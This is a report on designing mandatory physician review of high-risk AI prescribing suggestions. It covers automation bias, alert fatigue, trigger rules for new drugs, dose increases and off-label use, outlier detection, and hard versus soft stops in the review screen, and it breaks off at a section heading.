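# Mandatory physician review of high-risk AI prescribing suggestions

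## What forced physician review is and why it is used

Forced physician review is a safeguard that prevents a drug, dose or renewal proposed by software from reaching the pharmacy until a licensed physician has acted on it. The physician can approve the proposal, modify it and then approve it, or reject it. Reviewing every proposal would use up much of the time the software saves, so forced review makes most sense for the riskier ones. These typically involve a drug the patient has never taken, a large increase in dose, or off-label use (a condition, patient group or dose that the drug's approved label does not cover).

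### From proposal to patient

Suppose a woman's blood pressure stays high on her current tablet, and software with access to her record proposes adding a second drug. The proposal is only an AI suggestion, and no pharmacist can dispense it. A trigger, which is a rule or score that decides which suggestions need a physician, sends this one to a review gate because her record shows no earlier use of the drug. The suggestion waits there until a physician reads her latest kidney results, halves the starting dose and approves it. Once approved, it is a prescription. A pharmacist then checks it against her other medicines and hands over the tablets.

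Renewing an existing prescription might take a shorter route than getting a new medicine. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic, an AI renewal service in Utah, handles such a request. Its chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. The service is designed to send requests without problems straight to a local pharmacy and the rest to a doctor, but in the opening phase doctors review every order.

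Physician review comes before the order because later steps largely take the order as given. Most pharmacy laws assume that a physician has personally approved each renewal, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. An overdose at a San Francisco hospital shows how a mistaken order can pass through the later steps. The patient, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia, had come in for a colonoscopy. The hospital's computer sent the order for his antibiotic to a pharmacy robot, which collected the tablets and sent them to his floor, according to a passage from Robert Wachter's book reproduced on the blog Rough Type. There, a barcode scan compared the pills with the order, which was wrong. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose seemed like a lot, but her scan of the first pill confirmed 39 pills as the intended dose,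 and she gave him all 39.

Designers of medical record systems distinguish barriers by how easily a clinician can get past them. A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can dismiss. A hard stop is a block that the clinician cannot pass alone, or cannot pass without a required action; the literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. Studies use these terms differently, which can confuse comparisons between them. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* classes an alert that demands a reason as a soft stop, while *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, so the same alert could fall into either category.

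The software cannot move a suggestion past a review gate, but a physician may need only a single click to do so.

### Who proposes and who checks

Software checked physicians' prescriptions long before it began proposing its own. In the older arrangement, called decision support, the physician chooses the drug and writes the order, and the software warns of problems such as a dangerous interaction or an excessive dose. With a review gate, the physician instead checks a prescription that the software proposes.

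Most of the older evidence comes from decision support. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, traces much of the literature on ignored warnings to ordering systems that flag drug interactions and wrong doses. Anyone designing a mandatory review step today has to draw on that literature, but some of it transfers poorly. Identifying which parts requires examining how people fail when they share a task with a machine.

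One failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the software raised no warning (an omission error). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine simulated cases, all of which included one medicine that was clearly wrong for the patient. In some cases the software warned correctly. In others it stayed silent about the real error and warned about a safe drug instead. In the rest the students knew that no software was checking. Students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases when the software was silent about it, compared with 49% when they had no software,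 even though the instructions had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

Clinicians can accept a computer's mistakes too readily in real care. The article *Black Box Warning* recounts a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that the patient did not need.

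Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings, caused by their number and low relevance. PSNet's primer points out that clinicians should ignore most alerts from ordering systems, because most have no clinical consequence, but the habit then extends to the alerts that matter. In its example, the Garcia overdose, the boy received about 38 times the right dose, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts."

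Alert fatigue is a popular concept, but it is loosely defined. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. A high rate of overrides, where clinicians dismiss a warning and continue with the order, does not prove fatigue, because the warnings may have deserved dismissal. The paper proposes measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That is a better test, but someone must judge which responses were appropriate.

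Automation bias and alert fatigue can be hard to tell apart. A physician may close a review screen within a few seconds because she trusts the software or because the previous forty screens were pointless, and the log entry may look the same in both cases. Showing fewer screens might reduce alert fatigue but do little about automation bias. Spending longer on a screen doesn't prove that a physician reviewed it carefully, either. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

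### What older evidence can tell the builder of a review gate

The human tendencies almost certainly carry over. Physicians defer to wrong suggestions from a language model, at least in diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for one group, and its diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so training alone did not protect them. Weariness probably carries over too. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of the Indiana health system Reid Health, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* that clinicians quickly disengage from tools that feel unreliable or create rework.

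High override rates for drug warnings in hospital studies give no reason to expect that physicians will reject many AI suggestions, because a careless click has the opposite effect at a review gate. A physician who clicks past a drug warning keeps her own decision, while one who clicks through a review gate accepts the software's. If anything, the same inattention would show up as a high agreement rate, the share of suggestions that physicians approve.

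The consequences of an error also differ. Students in Lyell's experiment who followed wrong advice left out a medicine that the patient could safely have had, whereas a physician who follows wrong advice at a review gate prescribes one that the patient should not have.

Forced review also differs from ordinary alerts in what the physician knows beforehand. A physician who gets a warning about her own order has already thought about the patient, while one required to review an AI suggestion may first encounter the patient on a screen, with a plausible answer already filled in. Most alert studies cannot measure that disadvantage. The Lyell experiment comes closer than most because each case gave the students a ready-made list of medicines to prescribe, so they were in effect checking someone else's choices. But they were students in a simulation, and the software warned about the listed medicines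 rather than recommending them.

### AI prescribing in late 2026

The term "AI prescribing" now covers very different products. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) applies it to everything from recommendations that physicians review to systems that renew prescriptions independently.

In more cautious designs, software informs the choice of treatment without drafting an order. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes one such tool, which Epic, a leading vendor of electronic health records, introduced in August 2026. It uses 320 million de-identified patient records to show clinicians which treatments have worked for patients similar to theirs.

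Some software goes further and drafts the order itself. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in February 2026 Oracle Health extended its AI agent to create orders, including prescriptions, during patient visits, and Epic released AI Charting, which turns the exam-room conversation into a draft note and suggested orders. Seven healthcare organizations were already using Epic's tool at its release, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. If a drafted prescription needs a physician's signature to take effect, that signature is already a minimal review gate. Whether a first-time drug gets closer review than a routine refill depends on whether anyone has built a trigger to distinguish them.

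In the most autonomous systems, the software itself issues the prescription. The known examples are in Utah, which has waived some of its rules so that companies can test such systems under phased physician oversight. Doctronic offers $4 renewals of about 190 medicines, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. August AI plans to renew about 148 medicines, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app has issued first-time acne prescriptions since October, from a list of eight creams and gels.

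### Why new drugs, large dose increases and off-label use stand out

Regulators have set roughly the same limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars Legion's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines, from starting new drugs or changing doses. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI works under the same limits. Nolla is an exception because it can start new drugs. Its chief executive defends this by saying that acne creams carry little risk, since the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

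Physicians review first prescriptions and large dose increases because the patient's history offers less evidence that the drug is safe for them. Someone who has taken a drug at one dose for two years has some evidence that they tolerate it. A first prescription has no such evidence behind it, so an unknown allergy or a bad interaction can surface with the first tablet. A large dose increase weakens the evidence, because a patient who tolerates 10 milligrams may not tolerate 40. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says she considers it dangerous to include medicines that need individualized doses in automated renewal.

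A drug's label sets out the conditions, patients and doses that the regulator has approved, and software can check a suggestion against it. When a suggestion is off-label, someone has to judge whether other evidence justifies the use. Off-label use is also the hardest of these cases to spot, because a prescription may name a drug and a dose without giving the reason for them, and a renewal can continue the use without anyone noticing.

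### The case for review and the case against it

Supporters of review argue that prescribing takes knowledge of the patient that a form or chatbot may miss. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, describes a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, and a clinician who works out whether the drug is the cause. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, imagines a long-stable patient whose kidneys have recently worsened or who has started another medicine. He wants software to recognize such cases and refer them, which still requires a clinician to receive them. Another argument concerns qualifications. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepts that refilling stable medicines is fairly low-risk and well suited to automation,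 but objects that human prescribers need years of supervised training and a license, while no common standard yet defines when an AI system is ready. These arguments rest on plausible cases rather than counted harms, and they assume that the reviewer has the relevant facts and reads them.

The first objection to physician review is delay, because patients go without the drug until a physician approves it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment. Review also takes up scarce physician time. The Utah office estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioral healthcare, and argues that automating routine renewals frees clinicians for harder cases. But about three months into the Doctronic pilot, the office wrote on its *Doctronic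 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The most troubling objection is that review can falsely reassure people. A physician who approves without looking adds no safety, yet the approval can make everyone who handles the prescription afterward less careful, much as the barcode scan settled the nurse's doubts about 39 pills. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them, so a pharmacist cannot tell from the name whether anyone has checked the prescription.

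## Choosing which suggestions a physician must review

A physician can correct only the suggestions that the review rule sends her. Phrases such as "a new drug" or "a large increase" are too vague for software, which has to compare fields in a record and return a yes or a no. Small differences in a rule's wording can determine whether the software holds a dangerous suggestion for review. Holding too many suggestions causes alert fatigue.

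### First-time drugs

A rule for first-time drugs has to define what counts as the same drug. The active ingredient and route (by mouth, by injection, through the skin) are a better basis than the brand name, because going by brand would make a switch from Zoloft to generic sertraline look like a new medicine. A combination tablet should count as new if any of its ingredients is new to the patient.

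The rule also needs a limit on how far back it looks. With a three-month window, someone who uses the same hay fever spray every spring would count as a first-time user each year. With no limit, a woman who took a blood thinner for six weeks a decade ago would count as experienced, although her kidney function, weight and other medicines may have changed. Twelve months is a reasonable default. Researchers who study new users of a drug often require six to twelve months without it, but they chose that window to get clean comparisons rather than to protect patients, so it is only a starting point here.

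A new drug in a familiar class should still count as new. Drugs in one class share their main effect but can differ in how long they stay in the body, how the kidneys clear them and which other medicines they interact with. Fluoxetine and sertraline, for example, are antidepressants of the same class, but fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks, much longer than sertraline. The class is more useful as a warning. If a patient has reacted badly to one penicillin, the system should stop a suggestion for any other penicillin.

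Missing history needs its own category. An empty list may mean that the patient has never taken the drug, or that the software could not find the records because she paid cash, received the drug in a hospital or lived abroad. Both cases should stop, but the reviewer needs to know which one she is looking at. The opposite mistake happens too, when a record shows a prescription that the patient never collected. Pharmacy dispensing records avoid most of that problem, though they can't show whether she swallowed the tablets. A workable rule would be:

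The system should stop a suggestion unless a pharmacy has dispensed the same active ingredient, by the same route, within the past 365 days. If the lookup of dispensing records fails or covers less than 365 days, the system should stop the suggestion and mark it "history unknown."

### Dose increases

The simplest dose rule divides the new daily dose by the old one and stops any rise above a set percentage. It needs a stable baseline, because if the software compares each dose only with the previous one, two increases of 40% both pass a 50% rule, although together they nearly double the dose. Comparing the new dose with the lowest one dispensed in the past 90 days catches the second increase.

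An absolute limit stops any dose above a fixed maximum, regardless of the patient's previous dose. Commercial dosing databases supply maximums for a single dose, a day or a lifetime, and vary them by route and by the condition being treated. This rule is good at catching gross errors such as Pablo Garcia's 39 pills. It works less well for frail patients, for whom a dose far below the maximum may still be too high.

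Fixed limits don't necessarily stop many prescriptions. *Descriptive analysis of prescription interception patterns* reports that software at a Chinese hospital checked 2,295,807 outpatient prescriptions against preset rules in 2024 and intercepted 2.3% of them. Of those interceptions, 55% were for treatment that would run too long and 28% were for excessive dose. An interception does not prove an error, but the split suggests that duration should be limited as well as dose.

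A cumulative limit applies to the total dose of an ingredient across all of a patient's active orders. Suppose a patient takes 3,000 mg of acetaminophen a day for arthritis, and the software proposes a combination painkiller containing 325 mg of acetaminophen per tablet, one tablet every six hours. Each order is below the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg a day, but together they come to 4,300 mg.

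Dose limits can also vary with the patient's weight and kidney function. *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* lists a German system from 2010 that calculated a maximum dose for each patient and warned when an order exceeded it by 30%. That margin prevents warnings about trivial excesses, but it is too wide for drugs whose toxic dose is close to the effective one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes compelling evidence that adjusting for kidney function benefits patients, but all of it comes from one study.

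Adjusted limits can be wrong if the data used to calculate them are wrong. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps hospital pharmacists in South Korea check orders for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. In pilot tests, about 13% of its alerts were technically wrong, partly because the software had retrieved outdated laboratory results. A rule that uses kidney function should therefore set a maximum age for the kidney test and stop the suggestion when the latest result is older.

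A review trigger based only on dose increases will miss harmful reductions, so drugs that are dangerous when underdosed need a minimum dose threshold as well as a maximum. For example, Jeong and colleagues cite meta-analyses of the newer oral anticoagulants in which off-label low doses were associated with more strokes and other clots but no fewer major bleeds.

### Sertraline and lithium

Applying a single percentage threshold to every drug can send the safer of two ordinary dose increases to review and let the riskier one through. For example, if physicians must review every increase of 50% or more, they would review a rise in sertraline from 25 to 50 mg a day (100%) but not a rise in lithium from 900 to 1,200 mg a day (33%).

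Under the current US label for sertraline, increasing the dose by 25 to 50 mg a week is routine. The label recommends a starting dose of 25 mg for panic disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and social anxiety disorder, and gives a therapeutic range of 50 to 200 mg.

The lithium label also allows dose increases, usually in steps of 300 mg, with a target of up to 1,800 mg a day in acute mania. These increases can be dangerous because the margin for error is small. The target blood level in acute mania is 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per liter, and toxicity becomes a concern from about 1.5. The level rises roughly in proportion to the dose, so a patient at 0.9 on 900 mg a day can expect about 1.2 on 1,200 mg. If her kidneys have meanwhile lost a quarter of their ability to clear lithium, the same increase takes her to about 1.6. Some common blood pressure drugs and anti-inflammatory painkillers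 can also raise the level.

Lowering the threshold to 30% would stop the lithium order, but it would also stop nearly every normal sertraline step, including 150 to 200 mg. Using a maximum daily dose instead would not help, because both orders are well below it.

| Rule | Sertraline, 25 to 50 mg | Lithium, 900 to 1,200 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 50% or more | Stops | Passes |
| Rise of 30% or more | Stops | Stops |
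| All orders together exceed the label's highest daily dose | Passes (200 mg) | Passes (1,800 mg) |
| Limit adjusted for kidney function | Passes | Stops only if a recent test shows reduced function |
| Drug-specific limits | Passes | Stops |

Drug-specific limits repair the rule by giving each medicine its own entry:

> For adults taking sertraline, an increase of up to 50 mg a day can go ahead without physician review if the last change was at least a week ago, the new daily total is no more than 200 mg, and the record shows no liver disease. Otherwise, a physician must review the suggestion. A physician must also review every lithium increase, and any lithium renewal at the same dose if the record lacks a recent lithium level or kidney test.

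Someone has to write and maintain these entries, and a formulary may contain thousands of drugs. A safe way to begin is to stop every increase for any drug without an entry, then write entries for the drugs that cause the most unnecessary stops. Drugs that cause serious harm also need entries early, because their renewals may also require a check.

### The drugs behind serious harm

Hospital data are the best guide to which drugs need review. *Emergency Hospitalizations for Adverse Drug Events in Older Americans* (Budnitz, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2011) used records from 58 US hospitals to estimate that drugs caused about 99,600 hospitalizations a year through the emergency department among people aged 65 or over from 2007 to 2009. The margin of uncertainty was wide, from 56,000 to 144,000. Four groups of drugs were involved in 67% of these hospitalizations. Warfarin, an older anticoagulant,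 was involved in 33%, insulins in 14%, oral antiplatelet drugs (which also reduce clotting) in 13%, and diabetes tablets in 11%. Medicines classed as "high-risk" for older people under a national quality measure were involved in only 1.2%.

That last figure is a reason not to use a list of drugs to avoid as a trigger for review. The figure may be low partly because physicians already avoid those drugs, so few patients take them. The data are limited to harm that the treating clinician attributed to a drug, and they predate newer anticoagulants such as apixaban, which many patients now take instead of warfarin.

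Nearly two-thirds of the hospitalizations were unintentional overdoses, and this complicates trigger design. Budnitz and colleagues counted any excessive effect of the drug as an overdose, even at the prescribed dose. Someone who has taken the same amount of warfarin for years can start to bleed after an illness or a course of antibiotics. The next renewal involves no new drug or dose increase, so neither trigger would stop it. For warfarin, as for lithium, the entry should require a recent blood test before a renewal can pass.

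The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, publishes lists of drugs especially likely to cause serious harm when someone makes an error with them. Its list for outpatient care, *High-Alert Medications in Community/Ambulatory Care Settings* (2021), was still the posted version in November 2025. It covers anticoagulants, insulins, opioids, chemotherapy, drugs that suppress the immune system, sulfonylureas (a group of diabetes tablets) and drugs that pregnant women must not take. It also names individual medicines, including methotrexate and the epilepsy drugs carbamazepine, lamotrigine, phenytoin and valproic acid.

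The list overlaps heavily with the emergency data but is not a complete trigger for review. It does not name antiplatelet drugs such as clopidogrel, and it omits lithium. Health PEI's *High-Alert Medication List* (2026), from the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island, also omits lithium, so a system that copied either list would not flag the lithium increase. Health PEI does have a rule worth borrowing: any new medicine in a listed class counts as high-alert until the next update. Software can apply this rule by matching drugs by class rather than by name.

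ISMP's separate list for hospitals, *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), is less suited to choosing which suggestions a physician must review. In 2024, for example, ISMP added tranexamic acid for injection, largely because staff had confused its vials with those of similar-looking anesthetics. Reviewing the prescription can't prevent a mix-up in the operating room.

### Off-label use

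A rule that sends off-label prescriptions to a reviewer fails when the order gives no reason for the drug. Propranolol's label covers high blood pressure, migraine and tremor, but many physicians also prescribe it off-label for stage fright. Letting orders without a reason skip review misses every off-label use among them, while holding them all sends the reviewer a mass of routine prescriptions.

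Software can try to infer the reason for a prescription. Jeong and colleagues' system did this for the newer anticoagulants because the right dose depends on the condition. It assigned treatment of a clot if the record showed a recent clot, clot prevention after surgery if the order came from orthopedics around the time of an operation, and atrial fibrillation otherwise. The assigned reason matched the one pharmacists had documented in 252 of 284 prescriptions (89%). That may be accurate enough for checking a dose, but the system cannot identify off-label conditions because it assigns every order to one of three standard uses.

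Another approach flags drugs that match none of the patient's diagnoses. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a product called MedGuard for a year in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital. Some of the researchers work for its maker. MedGuard flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions and proposed diagnoses that would explain the drug. Physicians accepted at least one proposal in 57% of the flagged prescriptions, most often adding high blood pressure to the record. Many alerts were therefore caused by a missing diagnosis in the record rather than a questionable drug. A hurried physician might also accept a diagnosis just to dismiss the alert.

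MedGuard's criteria for a match came from 1.3 billion past prescriptions in Taiwan, not from drug labels, so they test whether a use is common. For nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, the diagnosis that physicians accepted most often was preterm labor, which the US label does not cover. A review trigger built this way would not flag the most common off-label uses.

A review gate for AI suggestions has an easier solution than either of these. The software can include a reason, in coded form, with everything it proposes. A suggestion without one is incomplete and should go back to the software rather than to a physician. Because the software could supply a convenient reason, the rule should also check that the patient's record contains that diagnosis:

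If a suggestion has no coded reason, the screening check should return it to the software. The check should stop a suggestion if the patient's record does not contain the coded diagnosis, or if the label does not cover the drug for that diagnosis, age group and dose. It should pass a renewal if a physician has already approved the same off-label use at the same dose for this patient and no other trigger applies.

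The final sentence of the rule limits the review workload. Most off-label prescriptions already need review the first time because the drug is new to the patient, so the off-label trigger mainly adds reviews of renewals whose purpose no physician has confirmed.

Labels are a strict standard because a use can be added to a US label only if the manufacturer seeks approval for it. Companies have little reason to pay for new trials of an old generic drug, so a well-supported use can stay off the label for decades. Drug compendia, such as AHFS Drug Information and Micromedex, are reference works whose editors review the evidence and also list off-label uses, often with a rating. They are more current than labels and include more uses, but their editors can disagree, so a builder has to choose one compendium and record which edition the software used. It makes sense to use the label to decide whether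 a suggestion stops for review, and the compendium to show the reviewer how good the evidence is.

Off-label prescribing is common enough to affect the review workload. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley and colleagues, 2006) matched 160 common drugs with the diagnoses that US physicians gave for them in a 2001 national survey. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label, as HealthDay reported. Of those, 73% lacked good scientific support, according to UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use*. Requiring review of only the unsupported uses would still have covered about 15% of all prescribing in the survey. The data are 25 years old, and some of those uses have since gained approval or evidence.

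Evidence of harm from off-label prescribing comes mainly from Quebec. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 primary care patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions. Physicians could document the reason for each drug in the record system. Off-label uses made up 11.8% of the prescriptions, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence. HMP Global Learning Network reports 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for approved use. The excess was in off-label uses without strong evidence, which is a good reason to show reviewers the compendium rating.

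The study cannot show that off-label prescribing caused the difference. A comment in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* points out that patients who receive off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable already, which may be why the original trials excluded them. McGill University's *BEWARE* reports another result from the same data that may be more useful to a builder. Patients on eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those on one or two, a much larger gap than the one between off-label and approved use. Current medicines are easy to count, and a builder could use the number to decide which suggestions a physician sees first.

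### Outlier detection

Fixed rules find only the errors that someone anticipated. Outlier detection looks for unusual prescriptions instead. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains that the software learns from past records how likely a drug or dose is for a given kind of patient, then flags very unlikely orders. For example, it can flag birth control prescribed for an infant boy without anyone writing a rule for that case.

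Most of the clinical evidence concerns MedAware, a commercial system from Israel. It flags drugs that do not fit the patient, doses far outside the usual range, and current medicines that have become unsuitable after a change such as a new blood test result. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya, 2017) checked a sample of its alerts against medical charts. About three-quarters were valid, and three-quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful, so a little over half of the sampled alerts were both valid and useful. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) compared MedAware with the existing warning software at two US academic medical centers, using outpatient records from 2009 to 2013. The existing software would have missed 68% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers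 judged about 80% of a sample of 300 clinically valid.

Those tests used old records, but *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes how Segal and colleagues ran MedAware live for 16 months, on top of the existing software on one hospital ward in Israel. It raised alerts on only 0.4% of medication orders. Ward staff judged 85% of the alerts valid, and 43% led to a change in later orders. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. The most important result for a review gate may be that 60% of the alerts came after staff had dispensed the drug, when the patient's condition changed. A gate that checks each suggestion only once, before it becomes a prescription, could not have acted on those alerts.

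A low number of alerts and a high share of valid ones do not show how many errors the software missed. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that in outlier systems, often more than 75% of alerts were correct. The studies did not systematically measure what share of all errors the systems caught. If a trigger stopped only one absurd order a year, all its alerts would be valid, but it would miss almost every error.

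Outlier detection may also work less well on AI suggestions than on physicians' orders. Human slips, such as a misplaced decimal point or a click on the wrong patient, tend to produce unusual prescriptions. Software that has learned from ordinary prescribing will tend to suggest ordinary prescriptions, so its mistakes may look normal for most patients but be wrong for the patient being treated. For example, 1,200 mg of lithium a day is a common dose, so an outlier system would flag it only if the system also took account of the patient's kidney function, blood lithium level and other drugs.

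Combining the methods seems better than choosing between them. In *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions*, Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020) combined rules with a model that ranked hospital prescriptions for checking. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that their system caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention. The system is useful for deciding what to check first, but as the only trigger for review it would have missed about a quarter of those orders.

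Jeong and colleagues used a stricter combination. Any order that broke a rule received the maximum risk score of 1, whatever the model predicted. For other orders, the score was the model's estimate of the probability that a pharmacist would need to intervene. Across three hospitals, the system flagged 522 of 1,880 anticoagulant orders (28%), including all 120 that pharmacists judged to need intervention. The result is impressive, but each test lasted only a few days and covered a single group of high-risk drugs. Catching all 120 also meant flagging 402 orders that needed no intervention, more than three-quarters of those flagged.

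### The model's own uncertainty

A trigger could also use the AI's uncertainty about its suggestion. A builder might run the same case ten times and stop the suggestion if the drug or dose varies, or stop any suggestion to which the model assigns a probability below a threshold. This approach needs no list of drugs and could, in principle, direct physicians to the cases that are hard for the software.

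There is very little evidence for this in prescribing. Only one of the 22 studies that Hêche and colleagues reviewed, published up to April 2025, used a large language model, and it was a proof of concept. The risk score in Jeong's system is also a probability, but it comes from a separate model that learned from pharmacists' past interventions, and it estimates how likely an order is to be wrong. It is therefore not an example of using a prescribing model's uncertainty, which measures how firmly the model favors its own answer.

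When information is missing, a model can be consistent and confident but still wrong. If the record lacks last week's kidney test, for example, the model may propose the same wrong lithium dose ten times out of ten. A rule that requires a recent kidney test would stop that suggestion without any estimate of confidence.

For now, the safest use of an uncertainty score is to add reviews to those the rules already require. A suggestion that passes every rule can still go to a physician if its uncertainty score is high, but a low score should not exempt a first-time drug or a lithium increase from review. Before using the score to skip reviews, a builder should have pharmacists check a random sample of the suggestions it would have let through, since reviewers' decisions can't show errors in suggestions they never saw.

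## Designing the review screen

Once a trigger stops a suggestion, the physician has to judge it from what she sees on a screen. The designer chooses what appears there and how much effort it takes to approve, change or reject the suggestion. Some of these choices still rest mainly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

### Hard stop or soft stop

The review gate already stops the software from proceeding with a suggestion until a physician approves it. The designer still has to decide whether the physician can approve it immediately or must first take another step, such as ordering a blood test or calling a pharmacist.

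An extra block can greatly change prescribing, but it can also keep patients from drugs they need. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania saw both effects in a randomized trial that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. They wanted to stop clinicians from combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people on warfarin.

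The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. In the intervention group, a pop-up blocked the order whenever a clinician prescribed one of the two drugs to a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could bypass the pop-up by phoning the pharmacist or by entering prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, as the reason for the order. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because bypassing it was deliberately inconvenient. In the control group, pharmacists phoned prescribers about the combination, as they had done before the trial.

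The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (14%). The difference is large, but the measure is crude. A clinician could have reordered the drug half an hour later, and a pharmacist's call in the control group may have come too late to count. Every abandoned order also counted as a success, although some patients need both drugs.

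The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so clearly useful that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm, then ended it after six months because four patients in the intervention group had gone without a drug they needed immediately, two without the antibiotic and two without warfarin. The board had not expected these delays, which lasted up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. Clinicians could have released each order by calling the pharmacist, so a way past the block protects patients only if clinicians use it promptly. The hospitals went back to having pharmacists call clinicians, and about 300 of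 their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

Later evidence favors hard stops but includes little data on patient safety. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies, most of which reported better care. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* adds that hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but that none compared rates of harm.

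Requiring clinicians to answer an alert may achieve nothing. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with an ordinary passive one, for orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, and found that the required answer did not improve prescribing. But gentler prompts can work when the advice is good. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* describes a recent randomized trial in which reminders based on behavioral science helped primary care doctors stop or taper potentially harmful drugs in older patients.

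Hospital infusion pumps show how to use both kinds of stop together. Pharmacists load the pump with a library of drugs and a range of usual doses for each. If a nurse enters a rate slightly outside the range, the pump displays a warning, and she can confirm the rate. If the rate is far outside it, the pump will not start until she enters a different one. Suppose a hospital sets a soft limit of 25 units per kilogram per hour and a hard limit of 40 for heparin, an injected anticoagulant. A nurse who types 28 instead of 18 gets a warning that she can dismiss, while one who types 180 cannot start the infusion.

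A review screen can fail in the same ways as the dose limits on infusion pumps. Nurses can often run the pump in a basic mode that skips the drug library, and entering the wrong patient weight makes the calculated dose wrong. The pump only checks whether a number is within a range, so it accepts a normal rate of heparin even if the patient is already bleeding.

It makes sense to let the physician approve most AI suggestions alone. The screen should block approval only when a fact needed to set the dose is missing, or when the order exceeds a limit that almost no patient should exceed. Someone with authority to lift the block must be reachable at any hour, and the physician should always be able to write her own prescription through the usual ordering system.

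### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

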